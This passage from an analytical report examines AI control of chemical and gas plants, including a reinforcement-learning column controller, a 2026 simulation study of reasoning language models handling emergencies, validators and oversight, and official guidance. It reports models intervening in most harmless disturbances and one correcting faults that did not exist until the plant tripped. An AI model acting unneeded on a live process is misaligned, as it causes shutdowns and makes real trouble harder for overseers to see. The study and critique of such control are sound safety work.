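This sequence is the best part of the case, and other companies could copy it whatever algorithm they use. Each step tested something the previous one could not. The simulator let the AI make mistakes, past data showed whether its commands made sense in real conditions, and the advisory period showed how the column responded to them. The last step removed the only human check on each action, which made the limits and interlocks essential.

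The AI therefore operates autonomously under human supervision, with no ordinary level controller beneath it to correct a bad setting. That was acceptable partly because the process is slow. Operators had managed with an adjustment every 15 minutes, which gives a person time to notice a problem. Kanokogi said people still have to monitor the AI from the control room, as they do with conventional controllers.

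### The operators who phoned

The AI ran the column for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or any product outside its specification. Yokogawa called it a world first, based on its own survey of AI that directly changes valve positions in chemical plants.

A member of the production team told Yokogawa that operators called him several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Nobody stopped it, and the product was fine.

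The operators' instinct that the column needed their intervention was wrong. The AI could adjust both valves at once, which colleagues at the plant say a person cannot do, so its moves looked strange even when they were right. Bainbridge predicted this difficulty. An operator who stopped the AI every time its moves looked strange would have lost most of its benefit.

But the calls also suggest that the operators didn't feel free to stop the AI on their own authority, although ENEOS says they could. They had nearly everything else they needed to check it effectively: a slow process, their own instruments, and recent practice at doing the job by hand. Managers also have a reason to say "leave it on" when a run counts as a record only if nobody intervenes. Waiting for an answer did no harm in this case, but it might on a faster process, so a company that relies on the off switch should tell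 operators to use it first and explain later.

The same team says operators are now comfortable with the AI and that people learn new techniques from watching it. That is good for morale, but comfort is a poor measure of safety, because an operator who no longer finds any of the AI's moves suspicious will not phone about a bad one.

### A year, then four

The 35-day run took place in midwinter, so it gave little evidence of how the AI would perform in summer. The AI resumed operation after a scheduled maintenance shutdown, and over the following year it handled outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C. In March 2023 the companies announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted it.

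The 2023 announcement and Yokogawa's later account differ, at least in wording, on whether the AI was still the same one after maintenance. The announcement says the same model could remain in use after the plant was modified during maintenance, and presents this as evidence of the model's robustness. Yokogawa's later account says a new, more stable version started in April 2022. Perhaps the old model would have worked and the team chose to improve it. The difference matters because a new model needs its own safety record, and the plant's staff were already working on another. They planned to keep the current model as a fallback in case the new one fell short of their expectations.

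The main benefit is a 40 percent cut in steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions compared with manual control. A footnote in the 2023 announcement gives the baseline as the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, which is only part of the plant's steam use and may be only part of the column's. The companies have not given the saving in tonnes or money. Still, the saving is unlikely to be a fluke, because the AI ran through all the seasons, and it could plausibly come from waste heat that the operators had been unable to capture.

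The AI holds the level within 5 percent either side of its target. The team would like to narrow this to about 2 percent.

In 2026 Sakura told a Yokogawa conference that the AI had been in routine service for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, without model-related problems. That is impressive, and much longer than any of the trials of Honeywell's assistants. The same statistics that apply to safety tests show how much this record supports, if failures happen at random. After a time T without one, the average failure rate is, with 95 percent confidence, below

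f ≈ 3 / T

The 35-day run alone would be consistent with a failure rate as high as one every 12 days. Four years of operation lowers that limit to 0.75 failures a year, or one every 16 months. The lowest failure rate that IEC 61511 lets a company assume for an ordinary control system is about one in 11 years. To support that rate, the AI would need to run one column for about 34 years without a failure, or 34 similar columns for a year.

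A four-year record is therefore enough to support a cautious assumption, such as one dangerous error a year, for an AI operating beneath a separate safety system. This holds only if the whole record belongs to one model and "model-related problems" includes every time the AI pushed the column towards a trip. An outsider would want to compare the number of alarms, trips and manual takeovers from all causes before and after the change, but ENEOS has not published those numbers.

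When someone switches the AI off, operators have to control these two valves by hand, because the ordinary controls could not manage them. In 2022 all the operators knew how to do this. Anyone who has joined the team since then may never have done it for a full shift, and the companies have not said whether staff still practise. Running the column by hand for one hour in each 12-hour shift would reduce the company's saving by only a twelfth, if operators used as much steam as they did before the AI.

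### Several agents at Fadhili

Yokogawa's next prominent project, at Aramco's Fadhili natural gas processing plant in Saudi Arabia, is closer to LNG. Several FKDPP agents there control acid gas removal, a step LNG plants also need before liquefaction.

In a typical unit, the gas rises through a column while a liquid containing amines flows down and absorbs the carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide. The liquid then goes to a second column, where steam heats it until it releases the absorbed gases, and a pump returns it to the first. Circulating more amine or adding more steam makes the gas cleaner but uses more energy. Operators who are unsure of the feed or the weather tend to use considerably more amine or steam than they need, and a controller that reacts faster can safely reduce the excess.

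Yokogawa (2025) announced the project that October. The company trained the agents on a simulator, assessed their reliability, and introduced them in three phases until they controlled the unit's core process. Engineer Live's *AI agency* adds that the agents took over one subsection at a time and that the plant's existing interlocks stayed in place. In the initial results, amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15 percent and electricity use by about 5 percent, the process became steadier, and operators intervened manually far less often.

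A detailed evaluation was still under way at the time, and its results do not appear to have been published since. The early figures are hard to interpret without them. Yokogawa gave no baseline and did not say how long the agents had been running. It is also unclear whether "amine usage" means the amount circulating in the loop or the amount added to top it up. The company also has not said how many agents there are, whether they set valves or setpoints, how often people have switched them off, or whether operators first entered the agents' advice by hand, as at Yokkaichi.

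The purity of the treated gas is the most important missing number, because an AI can always save steam by cleaning the gas less. Purity would matter even more in an LNG plant. Venture Global's proposed plant may have to remove 99.75 percent of the carbon dioxide in its feed gas to meet its limit. Savings from a gas plant with a looser limit would not carry over to LNG.

Using several agents adds a risk that Yokkaichi did not have. Suppose the gas leaves with 30 parts per million of carbon dioxide and the limit is 50. One agent cuts the amine flow and another cuts the steam, each adding 12. Either change is safe alone, but together they bring the gas to 54. Yokogawa describes its agents as "coordinated", so its engineers have evidently considered this risk, but the company has not explained how the coordination works or what happens if one agent stops.

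Engineer Live goes further than the evidence when it says the agents can adapt to situations that were not part of their training. Yokogawa's own definition limits this to "a certain extent". The magazine also says FKDPP needs no predefined model. This is true of the algorithm but misleading about the project, because the agents learned on a simulator, which is itself a model. If the simulator left out amine foaming, for instance, the agents could not have practised handling it.

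Fadhili shows that a large gas company was willing to let learned controllers run a type of unit that LNG plants also use. Until Aramco or Yokogawa publishes the full evaluation, it is much weaker evidence of safety or savings than Yokkaichi.

### What the Japanese government did

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) subsidised the Yokkaichi trial through a 2020 programme for advanced industrial safety. Keiichiro Kobuchi of Yokogawa proposed the trial to JSR. He already knew JSR's Masataka Masutani from a METI committee that was writing guidelines on the reliability of AI in plant safety.

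*Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (second edition, 2021), from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, uses the butadiene column as an example. People from the companies that built the system helped write the guidelines. This is common in technical fields, where few others know enough, but it means the example is not an independent endorsement.

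The guidelines address a real deadlock. One plant owner told the council that it could entrust only unimportant equipment to AI, because nobody had properly assessed AI's reliability, but that unimportant equipment might not need looking after in the first place. The council's answer is to match the effort to the risk. A company decides how much harm a wrong output could do and how easily people could prevent it, then reads off a level from 0 to 0.2. A higher level requires more thorough work on the data, the model and its maintenance. In simplified form, leaving out an intermediate category in which people confirm each output, the table looks like this:

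| Worst harm from an AI error | AI only informs people | AI acts directly |
|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury, or damage of ¥100 million or more | Full safety assessment | Full safety assessment |
| Other injuries, or damage of ¥10 million or more | 0.2 | Full safety assessment |
| Very slight injury, or smaller damage | 0.1 | Full safety assessment* |
| No injury and negligible damage | 0 | 0 |

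*Level 0.2 if the people at risk could easily get out of the way.

The "full safety assessment" is the SIL method from the functional safety standards. If the assessment gives the AI a safety function at SIL 1, the AI has to meet level 1 in the guidelines as well as the requirements of the standard. The council prohibits giving machine learning any safety function at SIL 2 or above, so if the assessment gives the AI one, the company has to redesign the system, for example by adding a conventional trip.

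When the company estimates the worst harm for the table, it may also take a separate trip into account, which can move an AI from the second row to the last. This is the official version of the argument for putting an uncertified AI under a simple safety system, and it likewise applies only to harm that the trip can detect and stop.

The table rightly shows a large step from advice to control. An AI that could cause a minor injury needs level 0.2 if it advises an operator, but a full assessment if it acts on its own. When the council published its worked example in March 2021, the Yokkaichi AI was still an adviser, and the example assesses it on the basis that the operator decides whether to use each value. Ten months later the AI was moving the valves itself. JSR was responsible for evaluating the safety of the new arrangement, but neither company has published that evaluation, so the public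 example covers only the advisory stage, which was the easier part of the project.

Another of the council's examples was designed from the start to send its output straight to the plant. It was developed by ENEOS Corporation, which now owns ENEOS Materials, and the AI company Preferred Networks. The system was required to report when conditions lay outside the range it had been trained on. The published requirements for the Yokkaichi system limit its output and call for stable behaviour in varied conditions, but do not include such a warning. A warning of this kind would be useful in any closed-loop AI because it would help operators know when to pay attention, although no such detector is perfect.

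The ministries expect AI mainly to support human decisions for now, according to the Liaison Council's slides on the guidelines and its casebook. The Yokkaichi plant is ahead of these expectations but does not conflict with them.

Japan's rules on high-pressure gas also reward safety technology. Under a "super certification" that began in April 2017, a company with advanced safety management could run its plant for up to eight years between shutdowns instead of four. It could also choose its own inspection methods, make more minor changes without a permit, and renew its certificate every seven years instead of five (Nozawa, 2019). METI wanted companies to invest in connected sensors and big data. For a large plant, skipping one long shutdown in eight years could be worth far more than the steam saved on one column.

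METI later replaced this scheme. METI's *Initiatives to Promote Smart Industrial Safety* (2021) proposed a new certification only for companies that use technology and can maintain a high level of safety by themselves. It would be withdrawn swiftly after serious accidents or violations. Parliament created the certification through a 2022 amendment. METI's *Certified Advanced Safety Operators* (2024), which deals with city gas, lists conditions that include a commitment from top management and a working process for reducing risks. The benefits include changes to the timing of leak tests and equipment checks.

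These rules reward AI only indirectly, because the certificate depends on how a company manages safety as a whole. Drones or corrosion sensors may help a company qualify as much as an AI that moves valves. Neither Yokogawa nor ENEOS Materials mentions certification as a reason for the project, and the subsidy and the guidelines had a much clearer connection to the project.

The incentive could discourage caution if a company used AI to justify longer gaps between inspections. Closed-loop AI can mask a worn valve or a fouled heat exchanger, and the damage could stay hidden for as long as eight years. Regulators should therefore ask for separate evidence of the equipment's condition.

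### From one column to a whole plant

In choosing the ENEOS Materials task, Sakura's team looked for a process that needed frequent manual work but had a clear objective and useful data. They left alone the loops that PID or advanced process control already handled well. These were sensible engineering criteria, but they also selected a task that suits reinforcement learning, because a score can capture a steady level and low steam use. Nobody has written a comparable score for deciding whether to restart a pipeline or trust a sensor.

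The results justify trying the same approach on similar tasks in LNG plants, such as controlling the amine unit, where the process is fairly slow, the goal is measurable and a person or an automatic trip can intervene. Staff at the ENEOS Materials plant want to try it next on polymerisation, the step that turns butadiene into rubber, which they expect to be difficult.

However, adding such tasks one by one would not produce an autonomous plant, because their risks add up. Suppose a plant had 50 AI controllers, each with a record as good as Yokkaichi's. Four years without a failure is only enough evidence to conclude that each controller fails at most 0.75 times a year, so a total of about 37 failures a year across the plant would still be consistent with the records. The true number would probably be much lower, but the company would need more evidence to show it.

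Falling back on manual control does not scale either. One operator can adjust two valves every 15 minutes, which is eight adjustments an hour. If a network fault or a bad software update stopped all 50 controllers at once, operators would have to make 400 adjustments an hour, or one every nine seconds. A plant that relied on many such controllers would need conventional control loops that could hold each process in a safe state, even if inefficiently, until an operator could attend to it.

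The larger gap is in handling abnormal situations. The Yokkaichi AI has kept working through changes in weather and feed and four years of ordinary wear, but the companies have not described any case in which it diagnosed a fault. If something goes wrong, they plan to switch it off and let people take over. An AI that managed abnormal situations would have to work in the conditions where this one is switched off, and it could not learn to do that from a reward for holding a level.

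## A reasoning model handling abnormal situations in simulation

Like ENEOS Materials, most plants leave abnormal situations to people. *Abnormal Situation Management*, a page from the Mary Kay O'Connor Process Safety Center at Texas A&M University, presents it as normal that a person must step in when automatic control cannot handle a disturbance. In August 2026, Khalid Alhazmi of the Saudi chemical company SABIC published a test of whether AI could do that person's job.

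The study used general-purpose reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. They had no training specific to the task and were given no worked examples. The plant was simulated, and the AI acted without human approval.

### The plant and the 13 scenarios

The Tennessee Eastman process turns four gases into two liquid products and a by-product (*Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2026). It has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor that recycles gas, and a stripper that removes leftover reactants from the product. The plant cannot run steadily without control. According to *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026), the reactor gives off so much heat that a change in temperature risks a thermal runaway, in which heat speeds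 up the reaction, which then produces more heat. Simulated interlocks shut the plant down if the reactor reaches 3,000 kPa (30 bar) or 175 °C, or if any of three vessels gets too full or too empty.

Alhazmi switched off two parts of an established control scheme for this plant: the "composition trims", which correct the mixture of reactants, and the "override loops", which cut production as the plant approaches a limit. The reduced scheme was his baseline, and the complete one was the reference controller. The AI could switch the missing parts on, but Alhazmi did not tell it how the reference controller used them.

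In five of the 13 scenarios, the baseline handled the disturbance and the right response was not to intervene. In another five, the reactor pressure rose until the baseline plant tripped. The last three required a change in the product mix that the baseline could not make. Alhazmi ran each scenario with three "seeds", or patterns of random measurement noise, for a total of 39 episodes of up to 48 simulated hours each.

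### What the AI was allowed to do

A new alarm or a routine two-hourly check triggered the AI, at most once every 15 minutes and at most 12 times per episode. Each time, it had to return one diagnosis from a list of twelve and one action. It could change one of nine setpoints, switch on the trims or the overrides, start one of four prepared procedures (such as a staged production cut of 25 or 50 percent), do nothing, or command an orderly shutdown. It could not move valves directly.

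An ordinary program, the validator, checked every proposal. It first applied fixed limits to the size and frequency of changes. For a new setpoint or a newly activated component, it then simulated the next six hours with and without the action. It rejected an action that would cause a trip, bring one forward by more than six minutes, or use up too much of the margin to a pressure or temperature limit. The AI could revise a rejected proposal once.

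### From alarm to action

In one episode, the mixture of reactants changed and the pressure alarm sounded after 2.9 hours. Before the AI received any data, a conventional program summarized the plant's condition. It listed the alarm, the trend of each important reading, any controllers that had reached their limits, and any measurements that were inconsistent with each other. It also used the remaining margin and the rate of change to estimate the time left before each limit was reached.

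The AI could try an action in a simulator before proposing it, and it tried switching on the composition trims. It then diagnosed a composition upset and proposed switching them on. The validator accepted the proposal, and the trims came on at 2.95 hours, after a three-minute delay that Alhazmi had built in for thinking time. The AI later cut production and adjusted the reactor level. The plant ran for the full 48 hours, whereas the same disturbance tripped it after about six hours under the baseline.

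### The results

Alhazmi counted an episode as a success if the plant was still running within its limits at the end, and a diagnosis as correct if any of the AI's answers during the episode matched the true cause.

| Controller | Successes out of 39 | Trips | Correct diagnoses | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24 | 15 | – | – |
| Reference controller | 39 | 0 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high effort | 39 | 0 | 85% | $2.32 |
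| Claude Sonnet-5, low effort | 38 | 1 | 82% | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 2 | 77% | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 0 | 74% | $0.07 |

The main configuration was Sonnet-5 at high effort, where "effort" is how much computing the model may use before it answers. It correctly diagnosed the cause in all 15 episodes that tripped the baseline.

An AI that did nothing would have scored 24, so the other 15 episodes matter most. In those, the main model was more cautious than the reference controller. It kept the peak pressure slightly lower, at 2,774 kPa compared with 2,797 kPa, but fed in about 19 percent less of one reactant. A company would notice the lost production, although Alhazmi suggests that instructing the model to restore output once the plant is safe could fix this.

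The product-mix scenarios exposed a different weakness. In one of them, the AI took no action with any of the three seeds, and the product ended up 13.6 percentage points away from its target. These episodes still counted as successes because the plant stayed within its limits. The summary had shown the target and the measurement but not the difference between them. When Alhazmi added the difference, the AI corrected the product in all nine episodes.

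That result should worry anyone who wants to install such a system, because an AI that needs someone to calculate the important number in advance can miss a hazard for the same reason people do. At Freeport, too, the temperature readings were on the screen, but they were faint and unlabeled.

### Three trips

Sonnet-5 at low effort tripped the plant in the hardest scenario, a composition upset at high production. It misdiagnosed the upset as a sticking valve, switched on the overrides instead of the trims, and kept adjusting setpoints until the stripper was too full. At high effort, with the same noise, it identified the correct cause and cut production in stages while the trims took effect. More thinking may have made the difference, but language models vary from run to run, and Alhazmi did not repeat the episode to see whether low effort would fail again.

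GLM-5.2 caused a trip in a scenario that needed no action. The feed composition was varying at random and the reactor pressure was normal, but the model diagnosed several faults at once. It switched on both protective components, cut production and moved setpoints until the stripper ran too low. In its other failure, GLM-5.2 began with the correct diagnosis and the correct action. It then wrongly diagnosed the loss of a feed and corrected for that non-existent fault until the stripper overfilled.

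Alhazmi concludes that no single mechanism recurred, which is true of the reasoning, but all three trips happened at the stripper, whereas the baseline always tripped on reactor pressure. Changing flows to help one part of a plant can easily upset another part hours later. The validator did not prevent this because it checked each action separately, and each looked acceptable. Its simulator also did not include the actual disturbance. It would be sensible to add a limit on the combined effect of several actions, and a rule that stops the AI and calls a person if its first few corrections have not worked.

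### Interventions that nobody needed

Across the four configurations, the AI faced 60 episodes in which it should have done nothing. It intervened in 42 of them, and one of those interventions tripped the plant.

Alhazmi points out that the other 41 did no serious harm. But the baseline never tripped in these episodes, so the AI could only make them worse. If a plant had one such disturbance a week and the AI tripped it once in 60 times, the AI would cause almost one unnecessary shutdown a year. A single trip is too little evidence for a reliable rate, and it came from GLM-5.2, not the main model. Even so, intervening in 70 percent of harmless disturbances would be a poor habit in an operator. The people watching would also find it harder to tell when the plant was in real trouble.

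### Why removing the validator changed nothing

Alhazmi repeated all 39 episodes with the main model to test whether the AI had succeeded only because the validator blocked its mistakes. The first repeat removed the six-hour simulation, and the second removed the validator entirely. The plant stayed within its limits every time. In the original runs, the simulation had never blocked an action, and the fixed limits had blocked only three, all at or just beyond the permitted range.

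This is good evidence that the AI made the decisions itself, but it is no evidence that the validator would stop a dangerous one, because the main model never proposed one that the simulation caught. In the three episodes where AI tripped the plant, the validator had approved the actions that led to the trip. A test with GLM-5.2 would have been more informative, since the fixed limits rejected 27 of its proposals. Even without the validator, the AI could only choose from a short menu of actions, so it still could not operate a valve.

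Alhazmi describes the checks as an independent protection layer. They are independent of the language model, but the AI and the validator use the same simulator. If the simulator incorrectly models how the stripper fills, the AI will choose a bad action and the validator will approve it. A safety engineer doing a layer-of-protection analysis should therefore not multiply their failure probabilities as if they failed independently. The interlocks are much better protection because they act on the actual state of the simulated plant.

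### A fixed rule table did as well

Alhazmi also wrote a simple set of rules based on general alarm-handling practice. The rules cut production when the pressure became critical, switched on the protective components if an alarm persisted, and adjusted the matching setpoint when a level alarm sounded. They used the same summary, actions and validator as the AI, and kept the plant within limits equally well.

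The most important qualification to the study is that the dangerous scenarios all had a ready-made solution, because the trims and overrides were already in place and only had to be switched on. Engineers could have done that with a few lines of ordinary code, which an assessor could read and test. Alhazmi acknowledges that situations with no prepared remedy would be a harder test, and his scenarios included none.

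He argues that diagnosis sets the AI apart, since the rule table identified the cause in only 2 of the 15 dangerous episodes. But that comparison overstates the AI's advantage. Four of the five dangerous scenarios were versions of the same upset in reactant composition, so a program that always gave that answer would probably have scored 12 out of 15. The AI also had several attempts per episode, and its final diagnosis was right less often than the table suggests. Better diagnosis also didn't clearly make the plant safer, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the worst score and no trips. A correct diagnosis is still useful to the maintenance crew, who have to know what to repair.

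The success of the rule table supports using AI to help write control rules. *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls real-time control by AI "fraught with risk" and proposes that AI write conventional control programs instead. Its demonstration was tiny, with coloured lights representing a conveyor, a sensor and a robot arm. Schall (2026), in *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control*, also considers it unacceptable to put language models directly in charge of dangerous processes, and would check their proposals against the plant's piping and instrument diagrams. Official guidance likewise advises against using language models for safety decisions. I think a rule that AI helps to write and people can check is better for any situation that engineers can foresee. Live reasoning is worth its extra risk only in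 situations that nobody foresaw, which are also the hardest to include in a test.

### What 39 successes can prove

Suppose the 39 episodes were independent trials and a fair sample of what a plant might meet. The statistics that apply to tests of a safety system then put an upper limit on the AI's failure rate, with 95 percent confidence, of

1 − 0.05^(1/39) = 7.4 percent

Showing that the failure rate is below 1 percent would take about 300 episodes without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000. At $2.32 each, 3,000 episodes would cost only about $7,000. It would be harder to make them different from each other and typical of real trouble.

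Repeating a scenario with another seed is not an entirely new trial. The seed changes only the measurement noise, so the disturbance and the right response stay the same. The AI's answers also vary from run to run, so the repeats do add some information. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective number of trials:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results, from 0 (none) to 1 (identical results). With m = 3 and ρ = 0.5, the 39 episodes count as 19.5 independent trials and the limit rises to 14 percent. With ρ = 1, they count as 13 and the limit is 21 percent. Nobody can estimate ρ for the main model, because it never failed.

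The five harmless scenarios and the three product-mix scenarios also provide little evidence about how the AI handles emergencies. If only the 15 episodes that tripped the baseline are counted, the upper limit on the AI's failure rate is 18 percent. Counting the three runs of each scenario as one trial leaves five trials and raises the limit to 45 percent. An engineer could therefore not use these results to claim even the tenfold risk reduction that a company may credit to an operator's response to an alarm. That claim would take 29 independent successes.

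The choice of scenarios is a more serious problem than their number. Before any AI experiment, Alhazmi adjusted the severity of the disturbances so that the dangerous ones always tripped the baseline and never tripped the reference controller. This makes the comparison clear but leaves out every emergency the reference controller could not handle. If a fifth of real emergencies were of a kind the AI always gets wrong, and the test contained none of them, the AI could pass 3,000 trials in a row and still fail in one real emergency in five.

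Alhazmi did not simulate broken sensors or valves, such as a frozen level sensor, though "sensor fault" was one of the diagnoses the AI could choose. The AI matched a good automatic controller, but he did not compare it with human operators, so nobody knows whether experienced operators would have done better or worse with the same alarms. No published study has measured how much worse a language model of this kind performs in a real plant than in a simulator.

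### Earlier tests at Imperial College London

A group at Imperial College London has been testing language models on similar problems, and ABB has provided funding for some of the work. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) started with two simple tasks in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*.

In the first task, the AI had to find a route from a faulty state to normal operation through a diagram of permitted steps. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always found one within five corrections, usually in two to four seconds. A small Llama model found one in only 30 percent of the largest diagrams and often repeated a route the software had just rejected. A textbook search algorithm solves this problem perfectly, so the result shows only that a language model can follow the rules of a diagram.

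In the second task, the AI had to hold the average temperature of two small laboratory heaters while a fan cooled one of them. GPT-3.5's average error was 35 percent larger than that of an ordinary PID controller on the real equipment, and about three times as large in simulation. The models sometimes ignored heat losses or gave both heaters equal power although one was already hotter. In one case, the predicted temperature was 3.3 °C too high after only 30 seconds. These models are old, and newer ones would probably make fewer such mistakes, but a PID controller does this job with very little computing power.

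Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), working with Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg, moved on to fault recovery in *From Detection to Action*. They simulated a set of mixing tanks and a stirred-tank reactor and introduced faults such as clogged pipes, weak pumps and a cooling valve stuck almost shut. The AI received a map of the plant's equipment and permitted actions, and a simulation checked each proposal before it took effect.

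GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 60 runs on the mixing tanks and in 28 of 30 on the reactor. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 51 of 60 and 23 of 30. It failed in six of the ten runs with the stuck cooling valve. When the simulation rejected its first proposal in these runs, it never found an acceptable one within the permitted attempts. Having a validator reject wrong proposals does not help if the AI has misunderstood the fault.

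The task was in one way easier than Alhazmi's, because Vyas and colleagues deliberately left out diagnosis and had the monitoring software identify the fault for the AI. They also note that a simulator can only check responses to faults that somebody has modelled.

### A harder test

In November 2026 the group published a much more demanding benchmark, *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), which simulates an acetone plant with eight control loops, 22 alarms and 11 automatic safety functions. Half of its 20 fault scenarios involve two or three faults at once, and the faults include a pressure sensor that reads too low. Without AI, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop. With validated AI, three of the four models tested cut this to between five and eight.

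That looks much worse than Alhazmi's results, but the models were mostly small and the scenarios left less room for error. Seven scenarios were especially hard, including four with a loss of cooling that no single permitted action could have fixed. Of the other 11 that ended in a stop without AI, eight involved a failed pump with a working spare beside it. Starting the spare is the right response, but a conventional interlock could also do that.

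In one scenario, the AI lowered the level setpoint of a leaking drum, so the controller drained it faster and the plant stopped after about 23 minutes instead of 46. In another, the AI kept cutting production to deal with a blocked vent. It outlasted the fault but then ran a different vessel dry. This resembles the stripper trips in Alhazmi's study and suggests that language models give too much weight to the reading that set off the alarm.

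Validation seemed to matter more here than it did for Alhazmi. When GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes, the plant stopped in nine scenarios without a validator and in five when either a simulation or a set of fixed checks on evidence and procedures validated its proposals. There were 11 stops when a second call to the same model, which is not an independent check, reviewed each proposal.

These differences could be partly luck, because each combination ran only once per scenario. Even if the validated AI did no worse in any scenario, a gap of four scenarios would arise by chance about one time in eight (2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125). When the same model made decisions less often, it had seven stops without a validator and five to seven with one.

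Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, found a clearer division between what language models do well and badly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. It did best at reaching new targets away from normal conditions, where its error was at most about 36 percent of the error under model predictive control. When it only had to hold the column steady against disturbances, its error was about ten times larger. The safety check stepped in 590 times in one set of tests, 534 of them because the required purity lay exactly on a safety limit. A company that installed such a check without comparing its limits with its production targets could block good actions.

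### Whether the AI would be fast enough

Most of these experiments gave the AI more time than a real plant would.

| Simulated or laboratory plant | Task | Typical response time |
|---|---|---|
| Two heaters, real equipment | Hold a temperature | 34 seconds per decision |
| Two heaters, simulated | Hold a temperature | 12 seconds per decision |
| Mixing tanks | Recover from a known fault | 33 to 41 seconds per run |
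| Stirred-tank reactor | Recover from a known fault | 43 to 52 seconds per run |
| Acetone plant | Diagnose and recover | 8 to 405 seconds per decision |
| Tennessee Eastman | Diagnose and recover | 3 minutes, assumed |

The real heaters kept warming or cooling while the AI worked out its response, so the readings no longer matched the expected values. The AI then needed more corrections, and its average response took almost three times as long as in the simulation. For the acetone plant, Vyas and Mercangöz stopped the simulated clock during each decision, which avoided this problem but made the results look better than they would be in service.

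An AI can prevent a trip only if

t_detect + t_decide + t_act < t_trip

In Alhazmi's example, the baseline tripped about three hours after the alarm, so three minutes of reasoning hardly mattered. In the acetone plant's fastest scenario, the failure of a single pump stopped the plant in about seven minutes. The monitoring software took two minutes to confirm this fault in a separate test, which leaves about 290 seconds for everything else. Four combinations of model and validator, all of which checked each proposal with a detailed simulation, took longer than that on average. Faster computers would help, but it makes more sense to let a simple interlock start the spare pump and save the AI for slower problems. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) also lists delay among the main constraints on using these systems,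 along with the work of collecting plant knowledge and connecting the AI to existing safety equipment.

Some of the worst accidents develop over hours or days. The pipe at Freeport warmed for 123 hours, and Enbridge's staff puzzled over their alarms for most of a night, so even an AI that took 405 seconds per decision would have been fast enough. A reasoning model could be most useful in slow, confusing events like these. To test this, researchers could simulate both accidents, including the closed relief valve and the misleading leak alarms, and give the same evidence to an AI and to experienced operators.

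## AI-specific guidance and law: the 2025 joint guidance and the EU AI Act

Alhazmi's language model chose its own response to simulated emergencies. A company that let a language model do this in a real gas plant would go against the main official guidance on AI in industrial control. In the European Union (EU), it would probably also have legal duties from December 2027. But neither the guidance nor the EU's AI Act bans closed-loop AI or requires a person to approve each of its actions.

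On 3 December 2025, CISA in the US and ASD's ACSC in Australia published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which they wrote with seven partners: the FBI, an AI centre at the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber-security agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies state that the guidance is voluntary and creates no requirements. After an accident, though, an investigator or an insurer might well ask why a company had ignored it.

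### The four principles

The agencies' four principles are to understand AI, consider whether and how to use it in operational technology, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and fail-safes.

Understanding AI mostly means knowing how it fails. CISA and ASD's ACSC want operators to practise checking AI output against other evidence, such as another sensor or their own senses, and to keep the skills to run equipment without it. This advice assumes that somebody is on site, but it is sound, since people at Freeport saw the pipe off its supports while the control room missed the rising temperature.

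Before choosing AI, a company should ask whether an established tool would do the job. For example, ordinary code would have been enough for the temperature alarm that was missing at Freeport. If AI is the better choice, the company should ask the vendor where the model runs, whether it needs an internet connection, and what happens to the plant's data. It should also insist on being able to switch the AI features off.

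The agencies illustrate this with a fictional company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Before buying anything, the company sets targets of 25 percent less downtime and 15 percent lower maintenance costs, and limits how much network capacity the data may use. It sets no number for false alarms, asking only that they be rare, give context that operators can act on, and not tire them out. That is too vague, because false alarms largely determine whether operators keep responding to alarms. Elsewhere the agencies are more precise and tell companies to compare the number of false alarms with how often the real event occurs.

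Governance means deciding who is responsible for the data, the model and its maintenance. The company should also test the AI away from the live plant first and set thresholds at which control returns to non-AI systems. The agencies concede that international AI standards mostly suit office computing, and that AI may not meet the safety standards that plants have to satisfy.

The agencies distinguish AI that only recommends from AI that acts. A company can put recommendations through its existing procedure for approving changes. When AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them, so the agencies advise companies to limit active control "without a human in the loop". A safety threshold, an independent sensor or a change in the plant's state should trigger human involvement if the AI rewrites control logic. This requires much less of operators than approving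 every action, which fits the evidence that they cannot properly judge hundreds of small decisions.

The agencies give both safety and delay as reasons for keeping a human in the loop. Citing delay is odd, because a person usually makes the response slower. If an AI is too slow for a task, the remedy is a conventional controller or an interlock.

The 2025 joint guidance is more useful on fail-safes. Any process that AI runs should be able to fall back to ordinary automation or manual control, and emergency plans should cover failures of the AI. The company should also log the AI's decisions under an identity that no person or other machine shares. Otherwise, investigators could not tell whether the AI or the operator had closed a valve.

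### Which AI belongs where

The agencies use the Purdue Model, a standard way of dividing industrial networks into levels, to show where companies typically use each kind of AI.

| Level | In a gas plant | AI the agencies describe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and valves | None of its own, but supplies data for training |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a safe state |
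| 2 | Control-room systems | Models that notice early signs of faults and alert operators |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, such as the archive of past readings | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4–5 | Office networks | Language models and AI agents for planning and analysis |

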